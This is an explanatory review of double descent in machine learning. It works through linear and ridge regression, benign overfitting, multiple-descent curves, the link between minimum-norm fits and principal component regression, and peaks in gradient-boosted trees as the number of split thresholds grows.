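Hastie and colleagues worked out the limit in which n and p grow together at a fixed ratio, for a wider range of problems. Their starting point is a model that contains every relevant feature. Suppose that all features are independent with variance 1 and that the squared coefficients sum to r². The limiting test error is σ²/(1 − p/n) below the threshold, and above it

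σ² + r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n)

In this setting, the error in the second descent never gets as low as it does below the threshold. With very few features per observation, the error is close to σ², the lowest value possible. If the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 or less, the error beyond the threshold falls towards r² + σ², the error of predicting zero every time, without going below it. With a higher ratio, the error falls below that level and then rises back towards it. For r² = 25 and σ² = 1, the lowest error beyond the threshold is 10, at 1.25 features per observation. Any model with fewer than 0.9 features per observation has a lower error.

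However, each point on this curve is a different problem. A model with p features is fitted to a truth with exactly p relevant features, so the problem gets harder as p grows. When someone instead adds features to a fixed problem, a small model leaves out part of the truth. Hastie and colleagues call such a model misspecified. They let the share of the signal that the model misses shrink as (1 + p/n)⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means that the first few features capture more. They found that the lowest error lies beyond the threshold if the signal-to-noise ratio is above 1 and a is small enough. For example, with a ratio of 5, noise variance 1 and a = 1, the error is lowest at about 5.3 features per observation, then rises again. The gain is small there too, with an error of 5.62, against 6 for predicting zero.

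The second descent is far more useful when the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. For example, a handful of underlying traits might determine the label, while each of thousands of recorded variables is a random mixture of those traits plus measurement error. Each additional variable then carries information about the same traits, and the measurement errors average out. In this latent-space model, the test error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest as the number of features per observation goes to infinity. Hastie and colleagues note that this matches what practitioners report for neural networks. The 2019 experiment may be a similar case, because all its features are functions of the same 784 pixels. That would fit with the infinite-feature limit performing best.

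The result for independent features also holds for some dependent features. Hastie and colleagues proved that linear regression has the same limiting error on features from a one-layer network with random weights as on independent features, provided the network's nonlinear function has no linear component. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, lists linear regression, random features and kernel methods as the cases where the peak has been described rigorously, and notes that a complete theory beyond them is still missing.

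### A penalty that removes the peak

If the peak comes from dividing by tiny singular values, it should disappear once something prevents that division. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of squared coefficients, to the sum of squared errors. In the error formula, this replaces each factor 1/γ with γ/(γ² + λ). With λ = 1, a well-observed direction with a singular value of 10 is almost unaffected, since its factor changes from 0.1 to 0.099. For a barely observed direction with a singular value of 0.1, the factor drops from 10 to 0.099. The penalty also introduces some bias, because it shrinks real signal as well as noise. As λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which is why the latter is also called "ridgeless".

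Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that choosing the best λ removes the peak entirely in a model much like the one in the table. The inputs are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, and the model uses randomly chosen directions. With the best λ for each model size, enlarging the model never raises the expected test error. This holds for every finite sample size and every set of true coefficients.

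Their proof for the number of observations shows why. When the model contains all p features, the best penalty is λ = pσ²/r², whatever the number of observations. The expected test error at that penalty is

σ² + the expected value of Σᵢ σ²/(γᵢ² + λ)

where the sum runs over all p directions, and γᵢ is zero for directions that the data do not cover. Every term gets smaller as its singular value grows. An additional observation cannot lower any singular value, so it cannot raise the error. Without the penalty, new directions would enter the sum with tiny singular values and enormous terms, but λ in the denominator caps each term at σ²/λ.

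In the worked example, the large-sample formula from Hastie and colleagues gives a tuned ridge error of about 25.9 at 50 features, 25.8 at 100, 25.6 at 200 and 23.6 at 1,000. The error declines gradually, without the infinite peak. At 100 features the best λ is 940, so strong that even the best-observed direction, with a singular value of about 20, keeps only 30% of its least-squares coefficient. The model includes so few of the relevant features that there isn't much to learn, and the penalty keeps it from learning false patterns. At 1,000 features, tuned ridge and the minimum-norm solution have almost identical errors, although their errors differ enormously near the threshold.

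In practice, nobody knows the true coefficients or the noise variance. An analyst can still choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a fit to all the others. Hastie and colleagues proved that, at least for independent features with equal variance, this gives the same error as the best λ in the large-sample limit.

The guarantee does not hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case in which more data makes even tuned ridge slightly worse. Each input activates one of two features. The common one has a noiseless label, and the rare one, which turns up 2% of the time, has a label of plus or minus 20 at random. With the best λ, the expected error is below 8.157 for one observation and above 8.179 for two. Two observations can include one of each kind, and the same λ then applies to both, although the common feature needs no penalty and the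 rare one needs a huge penalty. They conjectured that such failures cannot happen with normally distributed inputs and constant noise, even if the inputs' variance differs between directions.

Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, settled the large-sample version of this conjecture. If the difficulty of the problem stays the same, the error of tuned ridge never falls as the number of features per observation grows, so more observations never hurt. Their proof uses the fact that averaging minimum-norm fits to many random subsets of the observations gives, in the limit, the same test error as a single ridge fit to all the data with a matching penalty. Averaging reduces variance in minimum-norm regression much as it does in a random forest.

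*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the result to test data that differ from the training data. On MNIST, the error of the best ridge model fell steadily as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images, even when the test images came from a shifted distribution. The paper also shows that a poorly chosen penalty generally produces an error curve that both rises and falls. A peak in a ridge curve therefore usually means that λ was too small, and the absence of one is evidence of good tuning.

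Removing the peak does not make the largest model the best one. In the misspecified examples of Hastie and colleagues, where early features matter more than later ones, tuned ridge predicted best near p = n, where the unpenalised fit predicts worst. In their latent-space model, the best penalty with many features was zero, because the measurement errors in the features already act like a penalty. Ridge shrinks each direction by a rule that depends only on that direction's singular value. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) shows that no other rule of this kind does better if the signal is spread evenly across all directions with nonzero variance. If the signal is spread unevenly, no choice of λ lets ridge reach the lowest error such a rule can achieve.

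Experiments support the theory even where its assumptions don't hold. Nakkiran and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random features of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small photographs of clothing, using 500 training images. With little or no penalty, test error peaked as the number of features grew, but the best penalty removed the peak. For small convolutional neural networks, the best penalty removed most of the peak, though its value differed by network size.

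### Fitting noise without harm

Even without a penalty, minimum-norm solutions can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. The inputs must have high variance along a few directions in feature space and low variance along a great many others. The minimum-norm solution can then spread the noise over the many weak directions, with a small coefficient on each. A new input has small, unrelated values along those directions, so their contributions to the prediction mostly cancel. Up to a constant factor, noise adds σ²(k/n + n/R) to the test error, where k is the number of strong directions and R is an effective count of the weak ones, equal to their actual number if they all have the same variance. With n = 100 observations, k = 5 strong directions and R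 = 10,000 equal weak ones, that is 0.05 + 0.01, or 6% of the noise variance. The total variance must also be small compared with n times the largest variance, because otherwise the fit loses too much signal. Benign overfitting therefore requires far more features than observations, and most of them must be unimportant for prediction. It is a stronger property than double descent. In the worked example, the error falls after the peak, but all directions have equal variance, and the final error of 23.6 is far above the noise variance of 1.

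*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of information. A model of any size that fits the training labels exactly has stored all of their noise, but models differ in how much of that noise affects their predictions at new inputs. On synthetic and real data, the amount of noise affecting predictions peaked near p = n, as did test error, and a small ridge penalty removed both peaks.

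Two other papers from 2026 examine whether the result depends on measuring coefficients by their sum of squares. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* covers a range of alternatives and finds that the answer can depend on the distribution of the inputs. For example, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values can behave very differently on normally distributed data than on other data. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* gives sufficient conditions for benign overfitting under another family of norms. As in the standard case, the strong directions must be few compared with the observations, and the remaining directions must be able to absorb the noise with little harm to predictions.

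### Data with no peak, or several

The rule that prediction error peaks at p = n assumes that the inputs vary in all p directions. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) compares ordinary random features with those from a linear echo state network, which feeds a sequence through fixed random connections and fits only the final layer. Inputs from the distant past fade so quickly in this network that its features vary along only a few directions, no matter how many features there are. Prediction error had a clear peak near one feature per observation with the ordinary random features and no peak with the network.

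On other datasets, the error can peak more than once. In a simulation by Nakkiran and colleagues, half of the 30 features had ten times the variance of the other half. As they added observations, the error of the unpenalised fit peaked near 15 observations and again at 30. At the first peak, there were just enough observations to fit the 15 high-variance features, and the other 15 still had little effect. Ridge regression with a tuned penalty had neither peak.

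Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, found a rule for the number and position of the peaks when different observations vary along different directions. As an extreme case, suppose that 30 of 100 observations have nonzero values only in the first half of the p features, and the other 70 only in the second half. The fit then splits into two separate regressions, each with p/2 features. The first peaks at p = 60, when it has 30 features, and the second at p = 140, when it has 70. At p = 100, where the textbook rule puts the peak, each regression has 50 features, so neither has equal numbers of features and observations.

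In less extreme cases the regressions overlap, and the rule of Huang and colleagues uses the pattern of zeros in a table of each observation's variance along each direction. If the data are normally distributed and none of these variances is zero, prediction error has a single peak at p = n, however much the variances differ.

Such patterns arise in ordinary practice. Data augmentation adds altered copies of each example to a training set, and copies of the same example are statistically dependent. Huang and colleagues made five copies of each example in a simulated dataset and shuffled the features within small blocks. The test error had several peaks, compared with one for the original data. They also pooled real gene-expression measurements with artificial samples from a generative model, and the test error had two peaks. Artificial samples are often less varied than real ones, so the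 pooled observations do not all cover the same directions.

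## Do extra features make a minimum-norm linear fit more complex?

With 10,000 training images, a minimum-norm fit on 20,000 features has twice as many coefficients as a fit on 10,000 features, but the labels determine only 10,000 numbers in either model. Curth and colleagues base their account of the regression curve on this fact, which can be shown with a single observation.

### Two coefficients, one fitted number

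Suppose we fit a linear model without an intercept to one observation with features x = (3, 4) and label y = 10. Any coefficients with 3b₁ + 4b₂ = 10 fit it exactly, and the minimum-norm pair is (1.2, 1.6). The input has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). A regression that uses only the distance along this direction has one feature, with the value 5, and one coefficient, 10/5 = 2. Multiplying the direction by 2 gives (1.2, 1.6) again. For a new input (1, 0), the two-coefficient model predicts 1.2. This input extends 0.6 along the direction, so the one-coefficient model also predicts 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

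If the label were 20, the coefficients would be (2.4, 3.2). Whatever the label, they lie on the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8), because the input alone determines the direction. Adding a third feature with the value 12 makes the input (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. The model now stores three coefficients, but the label still determines only one number, the distance along the new direction, which is 10/13 for a label of 10.

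The same holds for n observations and p > n features. Let V be the table whose columns are the n singular directions of the training inputs. The coordinates of the inputs along these directions form a square table, B = XV. Since the training inputs lie entirely in the space that the directions span, X = BVᵀ. The directions are perpendicular and have length one, so XXᵀ = BBᵀ. Putting this into the minimum-norm formula gives

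b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = VBᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹y = VB⁻¹y

The last step requires B to be invertible, which it is if no training input is a linear combination of the others. The prediction for a new input x is therefore xᵀb = (Vᵀx)ᵀB⁻¹y. Vᵀx lists the new input's n coordinates, and B⁻¹y contains the coefficients from an ordinary least-squares regression of y on B, so the minimum-norm fit and the least-squares fit on B give the same prediction for every input.

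The result is older than the 2023 paper. Lind and Yu stated in *Understanding double descent through the lens of principal component regression* (2021) that regression on all the features equals regression on all the principal components. *Double Descent* (2024), a study of linear models whose data do not determine every coefficient, connects the minimum-norm estimate with a still older method, Marquardt's generalized inverse regression. Curth and colleagues added a way to use the equivalence to decompose the double descent curve.

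### Kept components and excess features

Principal components are the singular directions of the inputs, ranked from the one along which the inputs vary most to the one along which they vary least. Principal component regression keeps the top k of them, computes each input's coordinates along these and fits the labels to the coordinates by least squares. With all n components kept, it is the minimum-norm fit. (Analysts usually subtract each feature's average first and add an intercept. Curth and colleagues did this, and got identical results without it.)

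Any such model with p features has k kept components and p − k excess features. Fitting to the labels sets one coefficient for each kept component and none for the excess features. The excess features affect the fit only by changing the components' directions and the inputs' coordinates along them. Ordinary least squares with up to n features keeps every component, so it has no excess features. Past n features, the minimum-norm fit keeps n components, and each further feature is excess.

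The directions with the most variance do not necessarily predict the labels. Curth and colleagues cite the statistician John Tukey, who thought they usually would, unless nature is "downright mean".

"A U-turn on Double Descent" varied the number of principal components and the number of excess features separately, using the 2019 setting of 10,000 MNIST images and random Fourier features. Test error was U-shaped in the number of components when the number of excess features was fixed, and L-shaped in the number of excess features when the number of components was fixed. The 2019 curve joins two of these curves. It follows the U for zero excess features up to 10,000 components, where the right arm of the U is highest, and then follows the L for 10,000 components as excess features are added. The shapes were the same on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and when error was measured as the share of misclassified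 images.

They then stopped adding components earlier and added only excess features after that. As in the tree experiments, the peak in test error moved with the switch point, and switching early enough removed it. Switching back and forth several times produced several peaks, some at raw feature counts above n, although training error fell throughout. Models that stopped at fewer than n components never fitted the training labels exactly, but their test error still fell a second time.

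These experiments change the fitting procedure as well as the axis, because a model with fewer than n components drops directions that the minimum-norm fit would use. This resembles ridge regression, but ridge only shrinks the coefficients of weakly observed directions instead of dropping them. According to *Double Descent*, the two methods nearly agree when every direction is clearly strong or clearly weak. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, analysed data in which a few directions dominate and found that principal component regression regularises the model and prevents the peak at the interpolation threshold. So an early switch removes the peak for much the same reason as a ridge penalty does, and these experiments don't show that the peak in the unpenalised fit was illusory.

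### How excess features can help or hurt

A fixed number of fitted coefficients explains why the error might stop rising past n, but not why it falls. Curth and colleagues attribute the fall to a better basis. They measured one aspect of the basis, its condition number, which is the largest singular value of the kept components divided by the smallest. A high condition number means that small errors in the labels can cause large errors in the coefficients. As they added excess features, the singular values of the lowest-ranked components grew substantially, and the condition number fell most for models that kept many components.

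Adding a feature with training values c adds the matrix ccᵀ to XXᵀ, so for any fixed k, the k-th largest singular value of X can only stay the same or grow. *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) compared the condition number with test error, using 100 observations and up to 500 random features. Both peaked over the same range of features per observation.

Larger singular values do not guarantee better predictions, however, because a prediction also depends on the new input's value for the added feature. Suppose that the label of the observation (3, 4) is wrong by 1. The prediction for a new input (4, 3) is then off by 24/25, or 0.96. Now add a feature that equals 1 in the training observation and 100 in the new input. The training input becomes slightly longer, but the prediction error grows to 124/26, or about 4.8. The larger model is much worse here, although the labels determine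 only one number in both models. Random Fourier features cannot cause this increase, because a cosine has the same range for every input.

### Many peaks from the choice of data

In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) used badly behaved features of this kind to produce almost any error curve. They fixed n and added features one at a time, and each model included every feature that affected its labels. They drew the features independently and chose each one's distribution.

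They proved that while there are fewer features than observations, adding a feature can never lower the expected error, whatever the distribution. Least squares predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels. It uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that reproduce the new input exactly as a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each added feature is another condition the weights must meet, so their sum of squares cannot shrink, and neither can the variance of the prediction. The prediction has no bias because no relevant feature is missing.

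Past the threshold, Chen and colleagues could make the expected error rise and fall in any sequence they chose, starting at n + 8 features. Adding a normally distributed feature with a suitable variance lowers the expected error. Adding a feature whose values cluster around −μ, 0 and μ with equal probability can raise it by any amount. The largest jumps come from rare training sets in which all n values fall in the middle cluster, so nothing in the data limits the fit's predictions for values near μ. With 10 observations, the probability of this is 1 in 59,049, so an analyst with a single dataset would almost never see it. Chen and colleagues note that complicated curves rarely turn up outside such constructions, and that changing the order of the features changes the curve, even for the same data.

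Curth and colleagues took the idea of designing a curve from Chen and colleagues, but varied the order in which the model gains components and excess features without changing the data. Their claim that a second descent appears only at a switch between these two kinds of growth holds for the experiments they re-analysed, but it cannot be a general law of linear regression. All the features that Chen and colleagues add past n + 8 are excess, and the error can still rise and fall many times without a switch. The L-shape is therefore an observation about random Fourier features on images.

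Some other unusual peaks do fit the split if we count directions in the data instead of observations. Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, mixed inputs that vary in all directions with inputs along one fixed direction, and found the peak where the number of features equals the number of inputs of the first type. Suppose that 40 of 100 observations vary in all directions and the other 60 are multiples of a single input. The data then contain at most 41 directions, and features beyond that are excess. With plain least squares and no dropped components, the error peaks near 40 features, far from p = n = 100, and then falls, although the model never reaches zero training error because it cannot fit 60 noisy labels along one line.

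The split also explains the extreme case from Huang and colleagues, where 30 observations use only the first half of the features and 70 use only the second half. Up to 60 features, each new feature adds a fitted direction. Between 60 and 140, only new features in the second half add one, and after 140 none do. The two peaks occur at 60 and 140 features.

It works less well when the data contain every direction but some are much weaker than others. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) derives curves with any number of descents by giving groups of features widely separated scales. As in the simulation by Nakkiran and colleagues, the error can then peak when there are just enough observations to fit the strong group, though nothing switches at that point. In another example from Li and Sonthalia, the inputs are noisy, the labels depend on one direction, and the fit has a ridge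 penalty λ. When they varied the number of observations, the error peaked at 1/(1 + λ) features per observation, where no feature is excess. For λ = 1, that is half as many features as observations. When they varied the number of features instead, the error no longer peaked for large penalties, though the norm of the coefficients still did.

### Is the peak an artefact?

At every model size, minimum-norm linear regression picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among those with the lowest training error. Someone adding features one by one therefore does not change method at p = n, whereas an experimenter growing a forest has to switch from adding leaves to adding trees. The fit's behavior still changes at p = n because n training inputs span at most n directions, so further features cannot add new ones. This happens whether or not the person fitting the models knows about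 principal components.

The peak appears with almost any choice of features. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved a lower bound on the expected error that label noise causes. With n observations, p features and noise variance of at least σ², this error is at least σ²p/(n + 1 − p) for p ≤ n and σ²n/(p + 1 − n) for p ≥ n. For 100 observations, the bound is about σ² at 50 or 200 features and 100σ² at 100 features. The proof assumes only that the features have finite variance and that the matrix of training features has the highest possible rank, so the features may depend on one another. Random Fourier features, polynomials and the outputs of many random neural networks all qualify when the inputs have a continuous distribution.

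| Features | Fitted coefficients | Excess features | Minimum expected error from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.98σ² |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 8.2σ² |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100σ² |
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 9.1σ² |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.99σ² |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.11σ² |

These values are lower bounds for any design of features, so they also restrict the curves that Chen and colleagues can build. These bounds do not apply to the early-switching models of Curth and colleagues because those models are not minimum-norm fits to all their features. The last column falls from 100σ² to 0.11σ² while the number of fitted coefficients stays at 100, so that number alone does not determine the error.

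Double descent can occur even when the prediction problem stays the same as features are added, although the problem changes in some of the theoretical models. Bach (2023) proved this for a setting in which only the number of random projections of the inputs grows. Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, also kept the problem fixed. They added features in order of decreasing variance and assumed that the analyst knows these variances in advance. At most n components can be estimated from the training data, but the number of known components is not limited to n, so the analyst can continue past n with the minimum-norm fit.

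Without label noise, the error was U-shaped below n features, peaked at n and then fell again. For n = 300 observations and 1,000 features with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and random true coefficients of variance 1, their formulas give a minimum error below n of about 3.4, at 87 features, and an error of about 2.1 with all 1,000. Predicting zero every time would give 7.5. They proved that, without noise, some model with more than n features always has a lower error than the best model with fewer, whatever power of the rank the variances follow. With enough noise, the best model has very few features.

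The split and the singular values describe the same error, so Curth and colleagues are right to call their account complementary to the work on singular values. In the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, the error is a sum over the fitted directions. The split shows when that sum stops gaining terms, and the singular values largely determine how big the terms are. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* similarly attributes the whole second descent to how strongly the stored noise affects predictions.

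Curth and colleagues write of "apparent" double descent. Others go further, and Comesaña Cimadevila describes the critique as treating the curve as a possible "visual artefact" of plotting several kinds of complexity on one axis. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) rejects that reading for random Fourier features and linear regression, and concludes that double descent does occur there. Much depends on what "double descent" is taken to mean. The peak in error is real, because an analyst who deploys a minimum-norm model with p close to n will get terrible predictions however the axis is labelled. But the equivalence undermines the inference from the second descent that models predict better as they become more complex, since the coefficients added past n are not additional things learned from the labels.

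## Does boosting show double descent?

The 2019 boosting curve, like the forest curve, can be separated into curves for the different quantities that were varied. The peak that Kanoh found by varying the thresholds available for splitting cannot be separated this way, because the number of rounds, the depth of the trees and the number of models all stayed fixed.

### Fitting what is left over

Boosting with squared loss starts by predicting zero for every input. Each round then has four steps:

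1. Compute the residual of every training example, which is its label minus the current prediction.
2. Fit a small regression tree to the residuals.
3. Let each leaf predict the average residual of its training examples.
4. Multiply the tree's output by the learning rate and add it to the current prediction.

In a small example, boosting fits two-leaf trees with a learning rate of 0.85 to four training examples with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and labels 0, 2, 10 and 8. The best first split separates the first two examples from the last two. The leaf averages are 1 and 9, so the predictions become 0.85 and 7.65, and the residuals are −0.85, 1.15, 2.35 and 0.35. The second tree fits these residuals, and its best split separates the first example from the other three. The predictions are then about 0.13, 1.94, 8.74 and 8.74. The average squared training error falls from 42, when all predictions are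 0, to 1.92 after the first tree and 0.54 after the second.

The learning rate controls how quickly the model fits the training labels. If successive trees had the same leaves, each round would multiply the average residual in a leaf by one minus the learning rate. It would take two rounds to reduce that average to about 2% of its original value at a learning rate of 0.85, and 36 rounds at 0.1.

Unlike an extra tree in a forest, an extra round of boosting fits the error left by earlier rounds. Once the model has captured the real pattern, that error is noise. Adding rounds to a boosted model is therefore more like adding leaves to a single tree than adding trees to a forest.

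### The 2019 curve and its two halves

Belkin and colleagues boosted trees with at most ten leaves. Each split chose from a random subset of the features, whose size was the square root of the total (28 of the 784 pixels for an MNIST image). They used a high learning rate of 0.85 to reach interpolation quickly, and added rounds until the model fitted the training data. They then trained more boosted models with the same settings but new random choices, and averaged the predictions.

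Test error fell, rose and fell again, both in squared loss and in the share of misclassified examples. The overfitting before the threshold was strong in squared loss. This pattern was less apparent with a learning rate of 0.1, which Belkin and colleagues attributed to the regularising effect of small steps.

Each boosting round adds at most ten leaf values. A second model of 200 rounds adds as many as 2,000 at once, but it fits the same labels independently, and the final prediction is the average of the two models. The variance formula for forests therefore also applies to averaged boosted models.

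Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10,000 MNIST images, with a separate boosted model for each of the ten digits, and got the same double descent curve. Test error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of rounds when the number of averaged models was fixed, and L-shaped in the number of models when the rounds were fixed. When they began averaging after fewer rounds, the peak moved to the new switching point, and test error could fall a second time even in models that never reached zero training error. They found the same shapes on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Comesaña Cimadevila also saw a second descent in boosting only on the composite axis.

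Kanoh adds that the number of rounds is an awkward measure of capacity even on its own, because adding rounds also lengthens training. Tree depth is no better, because it changes both how many features a tree can combine and how it divides the inputs. A fair test of double descent in boosting needs a setting that enlarges the set of possible models without changing the training procedure.

### More places to split

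Kanoh varies the number of split candidates. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three widely used boosting programs, sort each feature's values into bins and consider splitting only at the boundaries between bins. Users normally treat the number of bins as a matter of speed and memory, and Kanoh suggests this is one reason it took seven years for anyone to report a peak along this axis.

Most of the experiments use CatBoost and the California Housing data, which has 20,640 rows and 8 numerical features. Each run trains on 1,000 rows and tests on 10,000, and the curves average five random splits. For each feature, Kanoh listed the midpoints between neighbouring training values, starting with the middle one, then the middle of each half, then the middle of each quarter, and so on. This order spreads the early thresholds across the feature's range. Kanoh then combined the lists by taking the next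 threshold from each feature in turn. The candidates are the first M thresholds on the combined list, so a larger set contains every smaller one. Only M changes between runs. Each model has a learning rate of 0.3 and a million rounds, and its trees have depth two, which allows four leaves.

At every point on this axis, the model has a million trees with four leaves each, or four million leaf values for 1,000 training examples. This raw parameter count is constant, so it cannot explain any change in test error.

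### Counting the independent paths

Kanoh describes the same boosted model in three ways to explain why thresholds might behave like features in linear regression. In the ordinary description, the candidates limit which leaves a tree can form. The second description defines a feature for each path to a leaf, such as "income above 3 and house older than 20 years". The feature equals 1 for inputs that follow the path and 0 for all others. The boosted model is then a weighted sum of these features, which makes it a linear model. Each round changes at most four of its coefficients, but the number of possible paths grows with M.

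Many paths are redundant. With one threshold on each of eight features, every tree of depth two is a combination of a constant, 8 single tests and the 28 products of two tests on different features. A sum of a million such trees is still a combination of these 37 functions, so the four million leaf values amount to at most 37 coefficients. A second threshold on the same feature adds one more single test, and its product with the first threshold adds nothing. For instance, "between 20 and 30 years old" is "over 20" minus "over 30". At depth two, the number of independent path features is therefore at most

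1 + M + (pairs of thresholds on different features)

With M = 47 thresholds spread as evenly as possible, seven features have six thresholds and one has five. Of the 1,081 pairs of thresholds, 115 lie on the same feature, which leaves 966 pairs on different features. The bound is therefore 1 + 47 + 966 = 1,014, compared with 972 at M = 46. If boosting on paths behaves like linear regression on features, test error should peak at about 47 candidate thresholds, where the bound passes the 1,000 training examples.

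Trees of depth three can also combine thresholds on three different features, and trees of depth four can combine four, so the bound grows faster. (One formula in Kanoh's paper stops short of the full depth, apparently by a slip, since the next one includes it.) Worked out in the same way for eight features, the bound passes the sample size at these values:

| Tree depth | Training examples | Candidates M at which the bound passes the sample size |
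|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 33 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 47 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 67 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 151 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 14 |

### A kernel made of trees

The bound counts the directions that could exist. The third description uses a similarity score for every pair of examples to show how many directions the training data actually contain, and how strongly. It comes from *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (Ustimenko, Beliakov and Prokhorenkova, 2022), which shows that a randomised form of boosting is a kernel method.

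For a single tree, two training examples score zero if they land in different leaves. If they share a leaf, they score n divided by the number of training examples in it. With n = 1,000, two examples in a leaf of 250 score 4, and two in a leaf of 10 score 100. Multiplying an example's scores by the residuals, adding up and dividing by n gives the average residual in its leaf, which is exactly what the tree predicts. Now average the scores over a great many trees built at random, without looking at the residuals. The result is an n × n table K. If boosting picked its trees in this random way, a round would change the training predictions f, on average, to

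f + (ε/n) K(y − f)

where ε is the learning rate and y the labels.

Some patterns of residuals across the training examples are eigenvectors of K, meaning that K only multiplies them by a factor, the eigenvalue μ. Each round removes a fraction εμ/n of such a pattern, so (1 − εμ/n)ᵀ of it is left after T rounds. The pattern in which all residuals are equal has μ = 1,000, and each round removes 30% of it. For trees with four leaves, the eigenvalues of K add up to at most 4,000, so the other 999 average at most about 3, and some are far smaller. At μ = 1, about 74% of the pattern is left after 1,000 rounds. After a million rounds, about 5% is left at μ = 0.01 and 74% at μ = 0.001.

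The rank of K is the number of patterns with a nonzero eigenvalue, and only these can be fitted. On the California data, when the number of candidates was close to the predicted value, the rank neared 1,000 and the smallest positive eigenvalue fell by several orders of magnitude. With more candidates, the rank stopped growing and the smallest positive eigenvalue rose again. Patterns with tiny eigenvalues amplify noise for the same reason that tiny singular values do in linear regression, where they cause the peak at p = n.

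Kanoh compared four ways of fitting the data. Kernel gradient descent applies the update above a million times. Kernel ridge regression directly computes where the update would end up with a very small penalty, λ = 0.00001. The other two are versions of CatBoost. One adds so much random noise to the scores of possible splits that it chooses its trees almost at random, as the kernel assumes. The other uses the default settings, so its trees follow the residuals.

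Kernel gradient descent closely tracked the randomised CatBoost, and both peaked near the predicted point, where training error was already close to zero. Default CatBoost also peaked. Kernel ridge regression peaked more sharply, which is consistent with it fitting a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of each pattern. For a pattern with μ = 0.001, that fraction is 99%, whereas gradient descent has fitted only 26% after a million rounds. Kanoh got the same result using CatBoost's own setting for thresholds per feature instead of the total M. With eight features, the predicted peak is then at six thresholds per feature.

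### What moves the peak

The kernel account predicts where the peak should occur, and Kanoh tested these predictions one at a time. The peak moved to smaller M with deeper trees and to larger M with larger training sets. Both shifts appeared in randomised and default CatBoost. A run with 10,000 training rows still showed double descent at depths two, three and four.

Label noise should make the peak higher without moving it, since K depends only on the inputs. Kanoh added noise by permuting the labels within a random 10% or 20% of the training set, and left the test labels unchanged. The peak stayed in roughly the same range of M and grew higher with more noise.

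XGBoost and LightGBM also had a peak at an intermediate number of thresholds. They grow trees and place thresholds differently from CatBoost, so the peak is unlikely to be specific to CatBoost. A random forest given the same numbers of thresholds improved steadily. Kanoh attributes the difference to the forest averaging labels within leaves, whereas boosting approaches the kernel solution, which divides by the eigenvalues. The forest is a limited control, though, because Kanoh also gave it trees of depth two. An average of four-leaf trees cannot come close to fitting 1,000 different labels, so the comparison shows that more thresholds are not enough to cause a peak, but it doesn't test a forest that interpolates.

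Kanoh saved each model at intervals from 10 boosting rounds to a million. There was no pronounced peak in test error after few rounds, but one emerged as training continued. The eigenvalues explain the delay, since boosting needs many rounds to fit the patterns that raise test error.

People who use boosting seldom train that long. The usual programs let them limit the growth and number of trees, and many users stop training when the error on held-out data rises. *MCGrad* (2025), for example, describes a boosting method for calibrating predictions at web scale that stops at the last round before held-out loss rises. Stopping early would probably hide most of the peak, as a well-chosen ridge penalty does in linear regression.

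### Eighteen datasets

Kanoh then repeated the comparison on 18 regression datasets from a public benchmark, again with 1,000 training examples and depth two, and with up to 256 candidates. The error is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared loss. Kanoh rescaled the labels to have variance 1 in the training data, so always predicting the average label gives an error of about 1.

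Any noisy curve will have some sort of peak. To guard against this, Kanoh used four of the five random splits to pick the two grid sizes with the largest rise in error between them, then used the remaining split to measure that rise and the fall from the peak to the largest grid. Kanoh repeated this with each split held out in turn.

| Method | Median rise to the peak | Median fall after it | Datasets with both a rise and a fall |
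|---|---|---|---|
| Default CatBoost | 0.402 | 0.462 | 18 of 18 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.886 | 1.879 | 18 of 18 |

A rise of 0.4 is large when a constant prediction has an error of 1. For default CatBoost, the median fall is bigger than the median rise, which suggests the finest grid often predicted better than the best coarse one. But the two medians may come from different datasets, so they aren't enough to confirm this for any particular dataset.

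The adjusted p-value is 7.63 × 10⁻⁶ for each method. If a rise and a drop were equally likely on each dataset, 18 rises out of 18 would have a probability of 1 in 262,144, and doubling that to allow for testing two methods gives 7.63 × 10⁻⁶. This is the smallest value the test can produce with 18 datasets, and it would be the same if every rise were tiny. It is good evidence that the shape recurs across the benchmark, but the size of the effect has to be judged from the medians. However, Kanoh devised the procedure after seeing the curves, and the datasets are less varied than their number implies. Five of them concern houses, and the one named "houses" has the same number of rows and features as the California data.

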